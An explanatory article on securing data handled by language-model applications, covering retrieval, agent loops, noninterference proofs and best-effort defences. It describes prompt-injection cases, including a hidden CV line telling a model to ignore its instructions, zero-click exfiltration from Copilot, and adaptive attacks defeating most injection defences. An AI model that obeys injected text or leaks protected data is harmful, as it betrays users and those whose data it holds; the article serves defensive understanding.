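# Hard and best-effort guarantees for data handled by language models

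## How an application feeds data to a language model

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and generates a continuation. It cannot access files or send messages on its own. In chat assistants, document search tools and automated office helpers, ordinary software around the model determines what text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out. Much of the text is private and some of it comes from strangers, which creates two security problems. The output may carry information to people who should not have it, and outsiders may steer the output by writing something that ends up in the input. Engineers use both hard guarantees and best-effort protections against these problems. Hard guarantees are properties of the whole system that hold whatever the model outputs. Best-effort protections, such as an instruction to keep a secret, lower the chance of a violation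 but fail if a model or a detector errs. Whether a protection is hard or best-effort depends on how data gets into the model and who acts on the output.

### One sequence of text

A chat application converts separate messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which models operate. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to a software library for running models, describes how. The program starts with a list of messages, each labeled with a role: "system" for the developer's standing directions, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. A template then joins the messages in order, with short markers between them. In the guide's example, a system message telling a chatbot to talk like a pirate and a user's question about how many helicopters a human can eat become one string, with a marker before each message. The markers are a convention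 the model learned in training, and two models built from the same base can use different ones. If the program omits the marker that opens the assistant's reply, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces an output. Besides system instructions and the user's request, the context often includes documents that the program has looked up and results from other software. Descriptions of available software functions also go in as text. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its service inserts them into the system message, where they count against the length limit.

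Nothing in this arrangement forces a model to treat one part of the context as instructions and another as data. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p‖d), where the model F runs on the developer's prompt p with the data d appended. In its example, p tells the model to fix the problems in a bug report d, so whoever files the report can put instructions in it too. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the same weakness in the templates that developers use to combine their own text with outside text. The boundary between the two is itself only text, so the model has to infer which parts carry authority.

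Developers train models to give some parts of the context priority, and they mark outside text with delimiters and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practice that does not create a hard security boundary. These measures can only make a model less likely to obey the wrong text.

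### Looking up documents

A model's training data does not include a company's current contracts or last week's minutes, so many applications search a document collection and paste what they find into the model's context. The technique takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which trained a document retriever and a text generator together. Commercial systems commonly skip the joint training and attach a search engine to an already trained model.

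Suppose an employee asks a company assistant how much parental leave she can take. Her question goes first to a piece of integration code, which Microsoft's documentation for its Azure AI Search product calls the orchestrator. The orchestrator sends a query to the search engine. The engine compares the query with an index that the company built in advance, and returns the best matches, by default no more than 50 for a text search. The orchestrator then assembles the model's input, which *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how well models use retrieved passages, writes as

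x = (τ, q, C)

where τ is the task instruction, q the user's question and C the set of retrieved passages. Only now does the model that writes the answer run. It produces an answer from x, and the application displays it.

The model received only the passages that other software selected and never opened the document store itself. That software could have selected differently, for instance by excluding every document that this employee has no permission to read. In a newer variant, which Microsoft calls agentic retrieval, a model first breaks the question into several narrower queries. That model has some influence over what the search looks for, but the search engine still runs the queries and returns the results.

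Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, follows much the same order with emails, chats and files. According to Microsoft's description of its architecture, Copilot gathers material the signed-in user has permission to see, adds it to the user's prompt and then sends the expanded prompt to the model.

### Acting in a loop

An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries out the actions the model requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The model requests an action through a tool call, which is structured output that names a function, such as one for sending email, and supplies its arguments, such as the address and the body.

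Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about securing agents, has a good example of what can go wrong. Alex asks an assistant with access to Alex's mailbox to handle the unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures, which the company has not released. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures and not entitled to see them early. Suppose Marco's email asks how the quarter went. A run of the agent could go like this:

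1. The program gives the model a context made up of the system instructions, descriptions of the mail functions and Alex's request.
2. The model outputs a tool call for fetching the unanswered emails.
3. The program fetches them from the mail server and appends their text to the context.
4. The program runs the model again on the longer context, and the model outputs a tool call for sending Marco a reply, with the wording of the reply as one of the arguments.
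5. The program sends the email, appends a note that it has done so, and runs the model again. This continues until the model outputs a closing message for Alex in place of a tool call.

By step 4, Priya's figures and Marco's question are in the same sequence of text, and the model is writing a message to Marco. Copilot's permission check would not help. It limits the assistant to what Alex may read, which includes Priya's email, but it does not restrict who receives the output.

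Step 5 matters most for security. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give pseudocode for the simplest agent of this type, which executes any tool call the model requests. But as they point out, the application is responsible for whether a requested call is executed, so ordinary code can check an email's recipient and refuse to send it. The code that executes a call may run on someone else's machines (Anthropic's servers execute web searches for its customers, for example), but conventional software still performs the action, not the model.

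### Confidentiality, integrity and prompt injection

Confidentiality is the requirement that information reach only those allowed to have it. The *confidentiality* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". For Alex's assistant, it means that Priya's figures must not reach Marco.

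OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, defines integrity in the textbook sense, as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. With language models, integrity also requires that untrusted parties not influence decisions or data that must be trusted. An assistant that answers email has to let the emails affect its answers, but Marco's email must not affect, for example, whether the assistant forwards Alex's other mail to a new address.

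Prompt injection is the standard way to break integrity. An attacker places text in data that the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which a malicious user types the text into the prompt, from indirect injection, in which the text arrives in a web page or an email and the user may be a victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. If this works, the candidate controls the recruiter's decision, although no secret leaks.

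The title of that post refers to an old attack on websites. A site builds a command in the database language SQL by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL gets the database to run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) puts prompt injection in the same family as this attack and the buffer overflows of the 1990s, and lists the remedy for prompt injection as "open". SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, but English does not. In measurements the paper cites, neither prompting nor further training reliably gave models a usable separation between the two.

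David C considers even the comparison dangerous because it may lead developers to assume that an equivalent fix exists. He prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can persuade to use them. The two works disagree mostly about which analogy will mislead developers less, and both conclude that protection has to come largely from restrictions outside the model.

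### Where bad outputs come from

On December 3, 2026, security researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three attacks, named ReLeak, that used planted text to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began with an email containing hidden instructions, and the victim did not have to open it (Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026). When the user made an ordinary request, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with other material, and private data was sent to the attacker's server through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft had patched all three routes by November 15, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

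The Microsoft post on information-flow control describes a similar attack on coding assistants. A stranger opened an issue, the equivalent of a bug report, in a public software repository and asked for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both could then post the private information as a public comment. In both cases the attacker broke integrity to break confidentiality.

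A leak can also start with a direct request. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) studies a trustworthy agent facing a person who wants information he has no authority to receive. Marco is in this position when he writes to Alex's assistant, and so is an employee who asks a company chatbot about a colleague's salary. In the paper, disclosure includes verbatim copying, paraphrasing, confirming or denying a fact, and making a selective edit that gives the fact away. If Marco asks whether sales beat last year's and the assistant replies that it would rather not spoil the good news, he learns that they did.

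Other leaks happen without anyone meaning harm. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that drafts an email to John's manager and mentions that John is talking to other companies about a job. The information is true, and nobody tried to extract it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, treats sending the right data to the wrong recipient as a violation in its own right. In the benchmarks it reviews, agents frequently share accurate information where it is inappropriate. Alex's assistant could do the same if Marco had written only to ask about lunch and the model added a friendly line about the excellent quarter.

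These causes overlap. If Marco emails to ask for the figures, that is a request, but if he also claims that Alex has already approved their release, the email begins to look like an injection. The cause matters a great deal for a detector that scans incoming text for hidden commands, because neither Marco's honest question nor his note about lunch contains any. It matters much less for code that restricts what the agent can do. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or an attacker's injection.

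### Telling the model and withholding the data

The obvious way to protect Priya's figures is to tell the model in the system instructions that the sales numbers are confidential and that it must not reveal them to Marco. This takes almost no effort and will often work. But the figures are still in the context when the model writes to Marco, so only the model's behaviour keeps them out of the reply.

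*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examined agents whose context already contained protected information for a legitimate reason. The attacker added a plausible instruction close to the task, such as a launch checklist or an audit requirement stating that another service needed certain personal details. Explicit written policy reduced unauthorised disclosures, but not consistently across models. A model could also put protected values into a tool call and leave no sign of them in its final message to the user, so a person who read only that message would have missed the leak.

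Alternatively, the program can leave the figures out of the context when it answers Marco. It starts a fresh model call that contains the system instructions, Alex's request and Marco's email, but not Priya's. Even if the model misunderstands the task or follows every instruction in Marco's email, it cannot copy numbers from Priya's email into the reply and can at worst guess them.

Withholding Priya's email works only if the figures can't enter the context another way, such as through a search function that can fetch the email during the call or a saved summary of the inbox from an earlier run. Marco must also be set as the recipient before the program assembles the context, whereas in the loop above the model read everything first and then picked a recipient. Withholding the email removes harmless information too, so if Marco also asks when the sales meeting is, and only Priya's email gives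 the date, the assistant cannot tell him. Microsoft's own treatment of the example leaves both emails in the context, and the program uses marks attached to each to work out who may receive the result.

Withholding Priya's email doesn't protect integrity either. Marco's text is still in the context when the model answers him, and if the agent can also edit Alex's calendar, Marco may be able to get it to move a meeting.

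## What it takes for a guarantee to hold whatever the model outputs

Leaving Priya's email out of the context protected the sales figures, and the argument for this did not depend on which model Alex's assistant uses or how well its developer trained it. Stating such arguments exactly requires a definition that allows any model.

### Every model, every pair of secrets

Let s be the secret, here the sales figures, and let M be the model, which responds to any context with text drawn at random according to some probabilities. Alex's request, Marco's email and the program's code stay fixed. Write View(M, s) for everything Marco sees when the program runs with model M and secret s. The program gives a hard guarantee of confidentiality against Marco if:

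for every M, and for all s and s′, View(M, s) and View(M, s′) have the same distribution.

In other words, if the quarter had gone badly instead of well, the probability of each possible reply to Marco would not have changed. Every hard guarantee must hold for every model M, given stated assumptions about the other components. An instruction to keep the figures secret is only best-effort, because a model could ignore it and copy its context into the reply. The instruction may still work in 999 out of 1,000 conversations with a particular model, but someone has to measure that rate, and measure it again for the next model.

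For the withheld email, the proof takes two lines:

1. Nothing derived from s reaches M, so M receives the same context under s and s′, and its output has the same distribution.
2. The rest of the program computes Marco's view from that output without using s, so the view has the same distribution too.

When an agent calls the model many times, the same argument applies at each call, provided that no tool result depends on s.

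The guarantee rests on an unstated assumption that M was not trained on s. The same M appears on both sides of the comparison, so the definition holds the model fixed while the secret varies. If a developer had trained M on Priya's mailbox, different figures would have produced a different model, and line 1 would fail even with an empty context.

Integrity has the mirror-image definition, with an attacker's text a in place of the secret and a trusted decision in place of Marco's view:

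for every M, and for all a and a′, Decision(M, a) and Decision(M, a′) have the same distribution.

Suppose the decision is whether to forward Alex's mail to a new address. If only a model call that has received nothing derived from Marco's email can request forwarding, the same two-line proof shows that Marco has no influence over the decision. The training condition still applies, because an attacker who planted text in the training data has already influenced M. The reply to Marco shouldn't have this property, since it ought to depend on what he asked, so a designer has to choose which decisions the guarantee covers.

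### Replacing the model with an adversary

One way to test whether a rule is a hard guarantee is to imagine a hostile person in the model's place. He reads every context, knows the program's code and writes whatever output he likes, but he knows nothing about the secret beyond what the contexts contain. Any strategy he could follow is a possible M, so a rule that he can break is not a hard guarantee.

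A guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs must hold even if an adversary chooses those outputs. The adversary would ignore an instruction to keep figures secret, but he could not pass on an email that he never received. If ordinary code refuses to send mail outside the company, he cannot use that code to email an outside address, though he can still write something damaging to a colleague. If a person approves each email based on a summary the model wrote, the adversary can write a misleading summary. If the program instead shows the actual recipient and text, the protection depends on how carefully the person reads them.

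Security engineers made the same assumption about people long before language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could run any program he liked, and wanted a conclusive demonstration that he could not reach data he had no right to. It did not accept attack tests as a substitute. When a team of hired attackers fails to break in, Anderson wrote, the security of the system is simply unknown. (At the time, no such team was known to have failed.)

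### A PIN the model never saw

Suppose s is a bank customer's four-digit PIN, chosen uniformly at random, and the program has kept it away from the model. If someone asks the model for the PIN and it answers "4071", that answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The chance is the same even if the model outputs some numbers more often than others, because the PIN was chosen without regard to which numbers those are.

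Withholding a PIN from a model cannot ensure that the PIN never appears in an output, because the model can produce it by chance. The hard guarantee is that the output carries no information about the PIN, so a reader who sees "4071" should still consider all 10,000 possibilities equally likely.

Conversely, a secret can leak even when its string has zero probability of appearing in the output. Suppose a developer adds code that deletes the customer's real PIN from every reply. If an adversary in the model's place lists all 10,000 numbers, the one missing from the list is the PIN. Line 2 of the proof does not hold here because the deletion code has to read s.

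Because the definition compares whole distributions, it also covers disguised leaks. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the condition for agents that use tools. For every context and every pair of secrets, they require the two distributions of the agent's raw output to lie within a distance δ of each other. Encoding, paraphrasing or splitting a secret across several messages changes the distribution just as copying it verbatim does, so nobody has to list the forms a leak might take. Li and colleagues use this condition as a standard for comparison and do not claim that their own system meets it. They also point out that no finite sample of runs can establish that a system meets it, which is the same point Anderson makes about attack tests.

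### Deterministic and hard

Costa and colleagues contrast "probabilistic" defences, such as model training and input filters, with the deterministic checks in their own system. The contrast suits their case, but whether a mechanism behaves the same way every time is a separate matter from whether its protection holds for every model. All four combinations occur:

| Protection | Same behaviour every time? | Holds for every model? |
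|---|---|---|
| A keyword filter that blocks replies containing a project's codename, meant to keep the name secret | Yes | No, the model can spell it backwards |
| An instruction not to reveal the codename | No, if the model samples its replies | No |
| Code that gives the model a file only if the user is on the file's access list | Yes | Yes |
| Code that randomises the data before the model gets it, with a proved limit on what the result reveals | No | Yes, up to the limit |

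The filter gives a hard guarantee that the exact codename never appears in a reply, but this is a much weaker rule than its owner wanted.

A yes-or-no secret illustrates the last row. The program flips a coin. On heads it gives the model the true answer, and on tails it gives a random one, so the model receives the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. Whatever the model then does, no output can be more than three times as likely under one value of the secret as under the other. The guarantee is hard even though it relies on randomness, but the two values no longer have to produce the same distribution of outputs, only distributions within a factor of three of each other. Differential privacy is the general theory of such bounds.

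### The reference monitor

The Air Force panel needed a mechanism that would work with a malicious user at the keyboard. It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the current user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

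- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system invokes it every time.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check turned off. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse.

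In an agent, the natural place for a reference monitor is between the model and the tools. A policy engine placed there is ordinary code that allows, blocks or refers a tool call according to fixed rules. It can still fail the old requirements for a reference monitor. If the engine checks every outgoing email but the chat window loads images from any address the model writes, data can leave unchecked, much as it did in the ReLeak attacks on Copilot. If the engine uses a second language model to classify calls as safe or unsafe, the mechanism is no longer small enough to analyse.

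Anderson also noted that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, the machine and its communication lines are physically protected, and the hardware works. A hard guarantee for an agent holds whatever the model outputs, but it too depends on assumptions like these.

### Noninterference

A reference monitor controls access, but the goal in Marco's case is that certain information has no effect on what he sees. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave this goal its classic form. They model a system as a machine that receives a sequence w of commands from various users and shows outputs to each. Take two groups of users, G and G′, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from G deleted. G does not interfere with G′ if:

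for every w and every user u in G′, the output to u after w equals the output to u after purge(w).

The research institute SRI explains noninterference to mean that one domain's actions do not influence the outputs another domain later sees. In the 1982 paper's example, if the commands for creating, writing, changing and deleting a file don't interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever others have done to it.

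In the mailbox example, this means that Marco must see the same thing if Priya's email is deleted from the history, which protects even the fact that she wrote. The definition at the start of this section varied only the figures, so it would let Marco learn that a sales email exists. Both definitions are forms of noninterference, the property that changing a protected input changes nothing a given observer can see, but they protect different inputs. The 1982 machine is also deterministic, so comparing its outputs is enough, whereas a language model requires comparing output distributions.

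Goguen and Meseguer set aside what users can infer from information they are allowed to see. If Marco may read a memo about a hiring freeze and the assistant discusses it with him, he may conclude that sales were poor. Noninterference still holds, because the assistant would have said the same thing whatever figures Priya's email contained.

### What a monitor can learn from one run

A policy engine can observe only the current run. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider identified which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a program step by step and stopping it before a forbidden step. Each run must satisfy or violate the rule by itself, and every violation must occur at a definite point and be impossible to repair later in the run. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Examples include access control and Schneider's rule that a program may not send messages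 after it has read a file. To enforce the second rule, a monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it refuses every send in the "file read" state.

Unlike rules of this type, noninterference cannot be checked by inspecting the record of a run. Suppose the assistant, with Priya's email in its context, writes to Marco, "Great quarter, see you at lunch." Whether this leaks anything depends on what it would have written after a bad quarter. If it would have written the same message, Marco has learned nothing about the figures. The record is identical whether or not the message would have been different.

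*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses its title as the name for rules about the whole set of a system's possible runs. One of its examples is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing the runs in which it chose a constant leaves a system that always outputs the secret. Removing runs can never break a safety property, but it can break this rule, so a monitor that blocks some runs may create a leak. The example also shows why a definition should compare probabilities, since if the three choices are equally likely, the original system already outputs the secret's value two times out of three.

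Monitors can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider noted that any monitor that stops information flow enforces a rule that implies the absence of flow but isn't equivalent to it. One such rule is "Send nothing to Marco once Priya's email has entered the context," which a program can check within a single run. If the figures don't affect when the email enters the context, and its contents don't reach Marco by any other route, then what he sees can't depend on the figures. However, the rule also blocks the harmless reply about lunch.

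Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for an agent, so they proved a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It stops secret data from flowing directly into places an observer can see, but the observer can still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Their proof treats the model as a deterministic function.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds another limit to Schneider's account of monitors by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's program can refuse to send an email, but it usually cannot stop a stranger from sending one. It therefore cannot enforce the rule "no hostile text ever arrives", even though a single run is enough to violate that rule.

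### Source, destination and meaning

The rules that work well for agents concern where data came from and where it is going. In one example from Costa and colleagues, an agent may take a consequential action only if everything that determined the action came from trusted sources. In another, it may send information through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the information. To apply these rules, code needs a record of each item's source and permitted readers, plus the list of recipients, but it does not have to understand the text. The second rule alone limits where the data can end up but does not stop an attacker from steering the agent.

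The argument about single runs doesn't rule out a guarantee that every summary the assistant sends is fair, since sending an unfair summary is a violation at a definite step. But Schneider's monitors need a test that a program can compute at each step and that always gives a yes or no, and nobody has such a test for fairness. A second model could act as judge, but an adversary in the first model's place would write the summary to persuade the judge. A stricter rule is available here too, but it would amount to sending no summaries. Code can check narrower things, such as whether every number in the summary also occurs in the source document. That check gives a hard guarantee, but a summary can pass it and still be thoroughly unfair.

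Injected text can exploit the same gap. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the bill described in a file, and an attacker has replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. If the user's instruction authorises the agent to act on whatever the file contains, a rule about sources won't block the payment. Distinguishing the attacker's bill from the real one would require judging what the request means.

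### A theorem for programs that call a model

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, proved a form of noninterference for programs that prompt a model, have it write code and then run that code. Their LLMbda calculus extends the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language of functions, with commands for sending text to a model, receiving a reply, and copying or clearing a conversation. Every value carries a label that can mark it as secret or untrusted, and results inherit the labels of whatever went into them. Conversations have labels too, and when a program runs code that the model wrote, everything the code produces inherits the label of the conversation the code came from. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about what the model replies or how the program converts replies into code.

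In one of the paper's examples, a program tells the model in a public conversation to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then sends the message "Set x = true". Either way, it next asks for the value of x. Without any checks, the answer would reveal the secret. The LLMbda interpreter stops the program at the second message, because a secret determined whether to send it. But if the secret is false, the program skips that message and can finish, so an observer who can tell whether the program finished still learns the secret.

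The only leak the theorem permits is that a secret may influence whether the program halts with a result. To state this for a random model, Garby and colleagues list each result the observer might see with its probability. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the program runs forever or gets stuck at a check. Two lists are compatible if a third list, also totaling at most 1, has every entry at least as large as the corresponding entry in both. The theorem is that, for every model, any two starting points that look the same to the observer give compatible lists.

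Suppose a program prints "done" with probability 0.7 under one secret and 0.9 under another, and otherwise hangs. The two lists of output probabilities are compatible because a list with "done" at 0.9 covers both. If the program instead prints "yes" with probability 0.7 under one secret and "no" with probability 0.7 under the other, a covering list would total at least 1.4, so no LLMbda program can behave this way when the observer isn't allowed to see the secret. If a program always finishes, compatible lists are equal, and the theorem reduces to the definition at the start of this section. Otherwise, the statistical distance between the two lists (half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries) is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing.

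That allowance can be large. Suppose a program picks "yes" or "no" at random, hangs unless its pick matches the secret, and otherwise prints the pick. The lists for the two secrets are "yes" at 0.5 and "no" at 0.5. A third list with total 1 covers both, so they are compatible. Yet every run that finishes prints the secret. Half the runs hang, and the program reaches the bound of 0.5. A loop outside the protected language that restarts stopped programs can collect a longer secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues describe this kind of weakness in CaMeL, an earlier system for securing agents.

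The proof uses a second, hypothetical way of running programs, which skips a computation and returns an empty value as soon as the computation acquires a label that the observer may not see. Skipping can remove points where a program gets stuck but never adds any, so each visible result is at least as likely as in an ordinary run. The skipping version never uses the secret, so it produces the same list of probabilities for both starting points. That list totals at most 1 and is the third list that compatibility requires.

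The proof is checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs and calls the model is also written in Lean, and another theorem shows that its results occur with the probabilities used in the noninterference theorem. This assumes that each reply is a fresh random draw whose probabilities depend only on the conversation so far, so a model service that carried memories between conversations would violate the assumption. The proof also doesn't cover the code that makes the network request to the model.

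LLMbda programs can use an explicit command to relabel untrusted data as trusted. A further theorem shows that this relabelling cannot expose secrets, though it can let an attacker influence actions. Developers still have to label each source correctly and put checks on the functions that send data out. If the mail function labels Priya's email as public, an LLMbda program can send her figures to Marco without violating the theorem.

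## Protections that depend on the model behaving as intended

An assistant often has to read the text that causes the problem. Alex's assistant can't summarise the inbox without reading Priya's figures, or answer Marco without reading what he wrote. If no code outside the model limits what happens next, the developer depends on the model to handle the text properly. Developers can make this more likely by instructing the model, marking outside text, training the model to rank its sources, and running classifiers to detect attacks.

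All four are best-effort protections, so only experiments can tell how well they work with a particular model and a particular attacker.

### Instructions to keep a secret

An instruction in the system message such as "do not reveal the sales figures" is just more text in the context. It works because developers train models to follow the system message. Anyone who relies on it assumes that the model will apply it in every situation it covers and that no later request will override it.

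*TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested a difficult version of this problem, in which a model has to use a secret without stating it. The test had 500 cases built from documents such as passports, payslips and contracts. In each case, the model was given a task that required passing private values to a tool, and was separately asked for one of those values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed the value in 93.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 87.2%. Of the 22 models tested, every one that completed more than 60% of the tasks also revealed the value more than 73% of the time.

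These figures look worse than they are, because the system prompt in that run did not ask for privacy. Someone who hands over a document and asks for the passport number on it normally wants an answer. The runs with a privacy instruction are more informative. Moon and colleagues tried four such instructions, which reduced leaks but made models fail more tasks. No model scored high on both privacy and task completion, and an automatic search for a prompt that improved both did little better.

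One result suggests that models applied the instruction too broadly and withheld the values from the tool as well. For corporate documents, the researchers added a sentence stating whether the user had authorisation. With the privacy instruction in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5's task accuracy was 30 percentage points higher when the sentence granted authorisation than when it denied it, and the model revealed the secret 26.4 points more often. (The paper's text describes the change in task accuracy as near zero for all models, but its table contains this exception.) Nothing verified the sentence, so anyone who could type it could weaken the protection.

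Newer models have done better on an easier task. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) gave nine model configurations trade certificates and an instruction to keep certain company names out of their answers. In 895 trials with adversarial requests, 52 answers (5.8%) contained a protected value, and three configurations never leaked. But 27 of the 52 leaks were refusals that quoted the value, so a test that counted refusals as successes would have missed them. The assistant would leak in the same way if it told Marco that it couldn't discuss the 12% rise in sales.

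Lee and Lee also ran a smaller test that included ordinary requests, and the models completed 219 of 220 with the instruction as the only protection. Those requests did not require the protected names, which probably explains why the instruction reduced task completion so much less than in TRAP. Five of the 220 answers included a protected value that nobody had asked for. All five came from a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and the other eight configurations had no such leaks in 160 trials.

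If a model leaks nothing in 160 independent trials, its true leak rate could still be as high as 1.9%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak, and these trials must be repeated for each new model.

### Marking outside text

To ignore instructions from untrusted sources, a model must distinguish their text from trusted text. Spotlighting, a 2024 technique, marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the last instruction in the context is legitimate.

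Both techniques are based on the assumption that injections succeed by distracting the model from its task, and that stating the task more clearly will prevent this. They appear to work very well on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with planted injections, where fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time with either technique in place.

But restating the user's task does not help if an attacker presents the injected instruction as part of that task rather than as a competing one.

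### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything in a retrieved document or tool result. A training example contains a conflict, such as a user's request to summarize an email that contains a different instruction. Training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction. After many examples, the model should also do this in conflicts it was not trained on.

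Google trained its Gemini models in this way. According to its security team, quoted by SecurityBrief, Google used an automated system to generate realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, and trained Gemini to continue with the user's original request. The team reported fewer successful attacks and no substantial loss of performance on standard tasks.

This kind of training works only if future attacks are similar enough to the training examples. MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks. A stronger approach generates new attacks against the model during training, so that the model can't just learn to resist an old list. This was the only kind of training that made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the types of attack used in it.

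### Classifiers that look for attacks

A classifier can check text before it reaches the main model. Usually, a developer trains a small language model on harmless prompts and known attacks. This classifier scores each new text, and the program blocks any text whose score exceeds a threshold. This protection is easy to add because it requires no changes to the main model.

A classifier that screens for prompt injections works only if attacks look different from honest text. Lowering its threshold for flagging a message catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails contain injections, and the classifier catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. A company that blocks flagged emails would lose about 100 legitimate ones to stop 9 attacks, and would probably raise the threshold.

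Some detectors examine the effect of a text rather than its wording. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and treats failure as a sign that the text changed the model's behaviour. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused it. Both methods assume that an injection will have the same effect during the check as in normal use.

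### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who knows that a company uses Spotlighting will look for attacks that it doesn't stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the defence they face. Some of the defences target injections, and others target jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own restrictions.

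The automated attacks worked as a loop. A program proposed an attack, ran the defended system, scored how close the attack came to its goal and used the score to improve the next proposal. The results for injection defences were poor:

| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking or repeating text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% of cases tested |
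| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The attack redirected the model to the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy against Data Sentinel, about the same as with no defence. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Many successful injections resembled ordinary workplace text, so a classifier could have caught them only by flagging legitimate text much more often.

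Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all.

The test conditions deliberately favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, when searching for ways past the classifiers, received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The tests also differed between defences, so the table does not rank them. But the reported attack success rates for most of these defences were originally close to zero. The adaptive results show that those earlier figures measured resistance to particular texts, which an attacker can quickly replace.

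### Better models and better attackers

Models have become much harder to attack. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that participants in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan got all 50 agents to violate their policies, with about one violation per 25 chats. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from several AI companies and the US and British government institutes that test AI, reported on a later Gray Swan competition devoted to indirect injection. By the autumn of 2026, attacks from that competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

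Developers' own figures point the same way:

- OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The failure rate is nearly 300 times higher for indirect injection, which is the kind that threatens an agent reading email.
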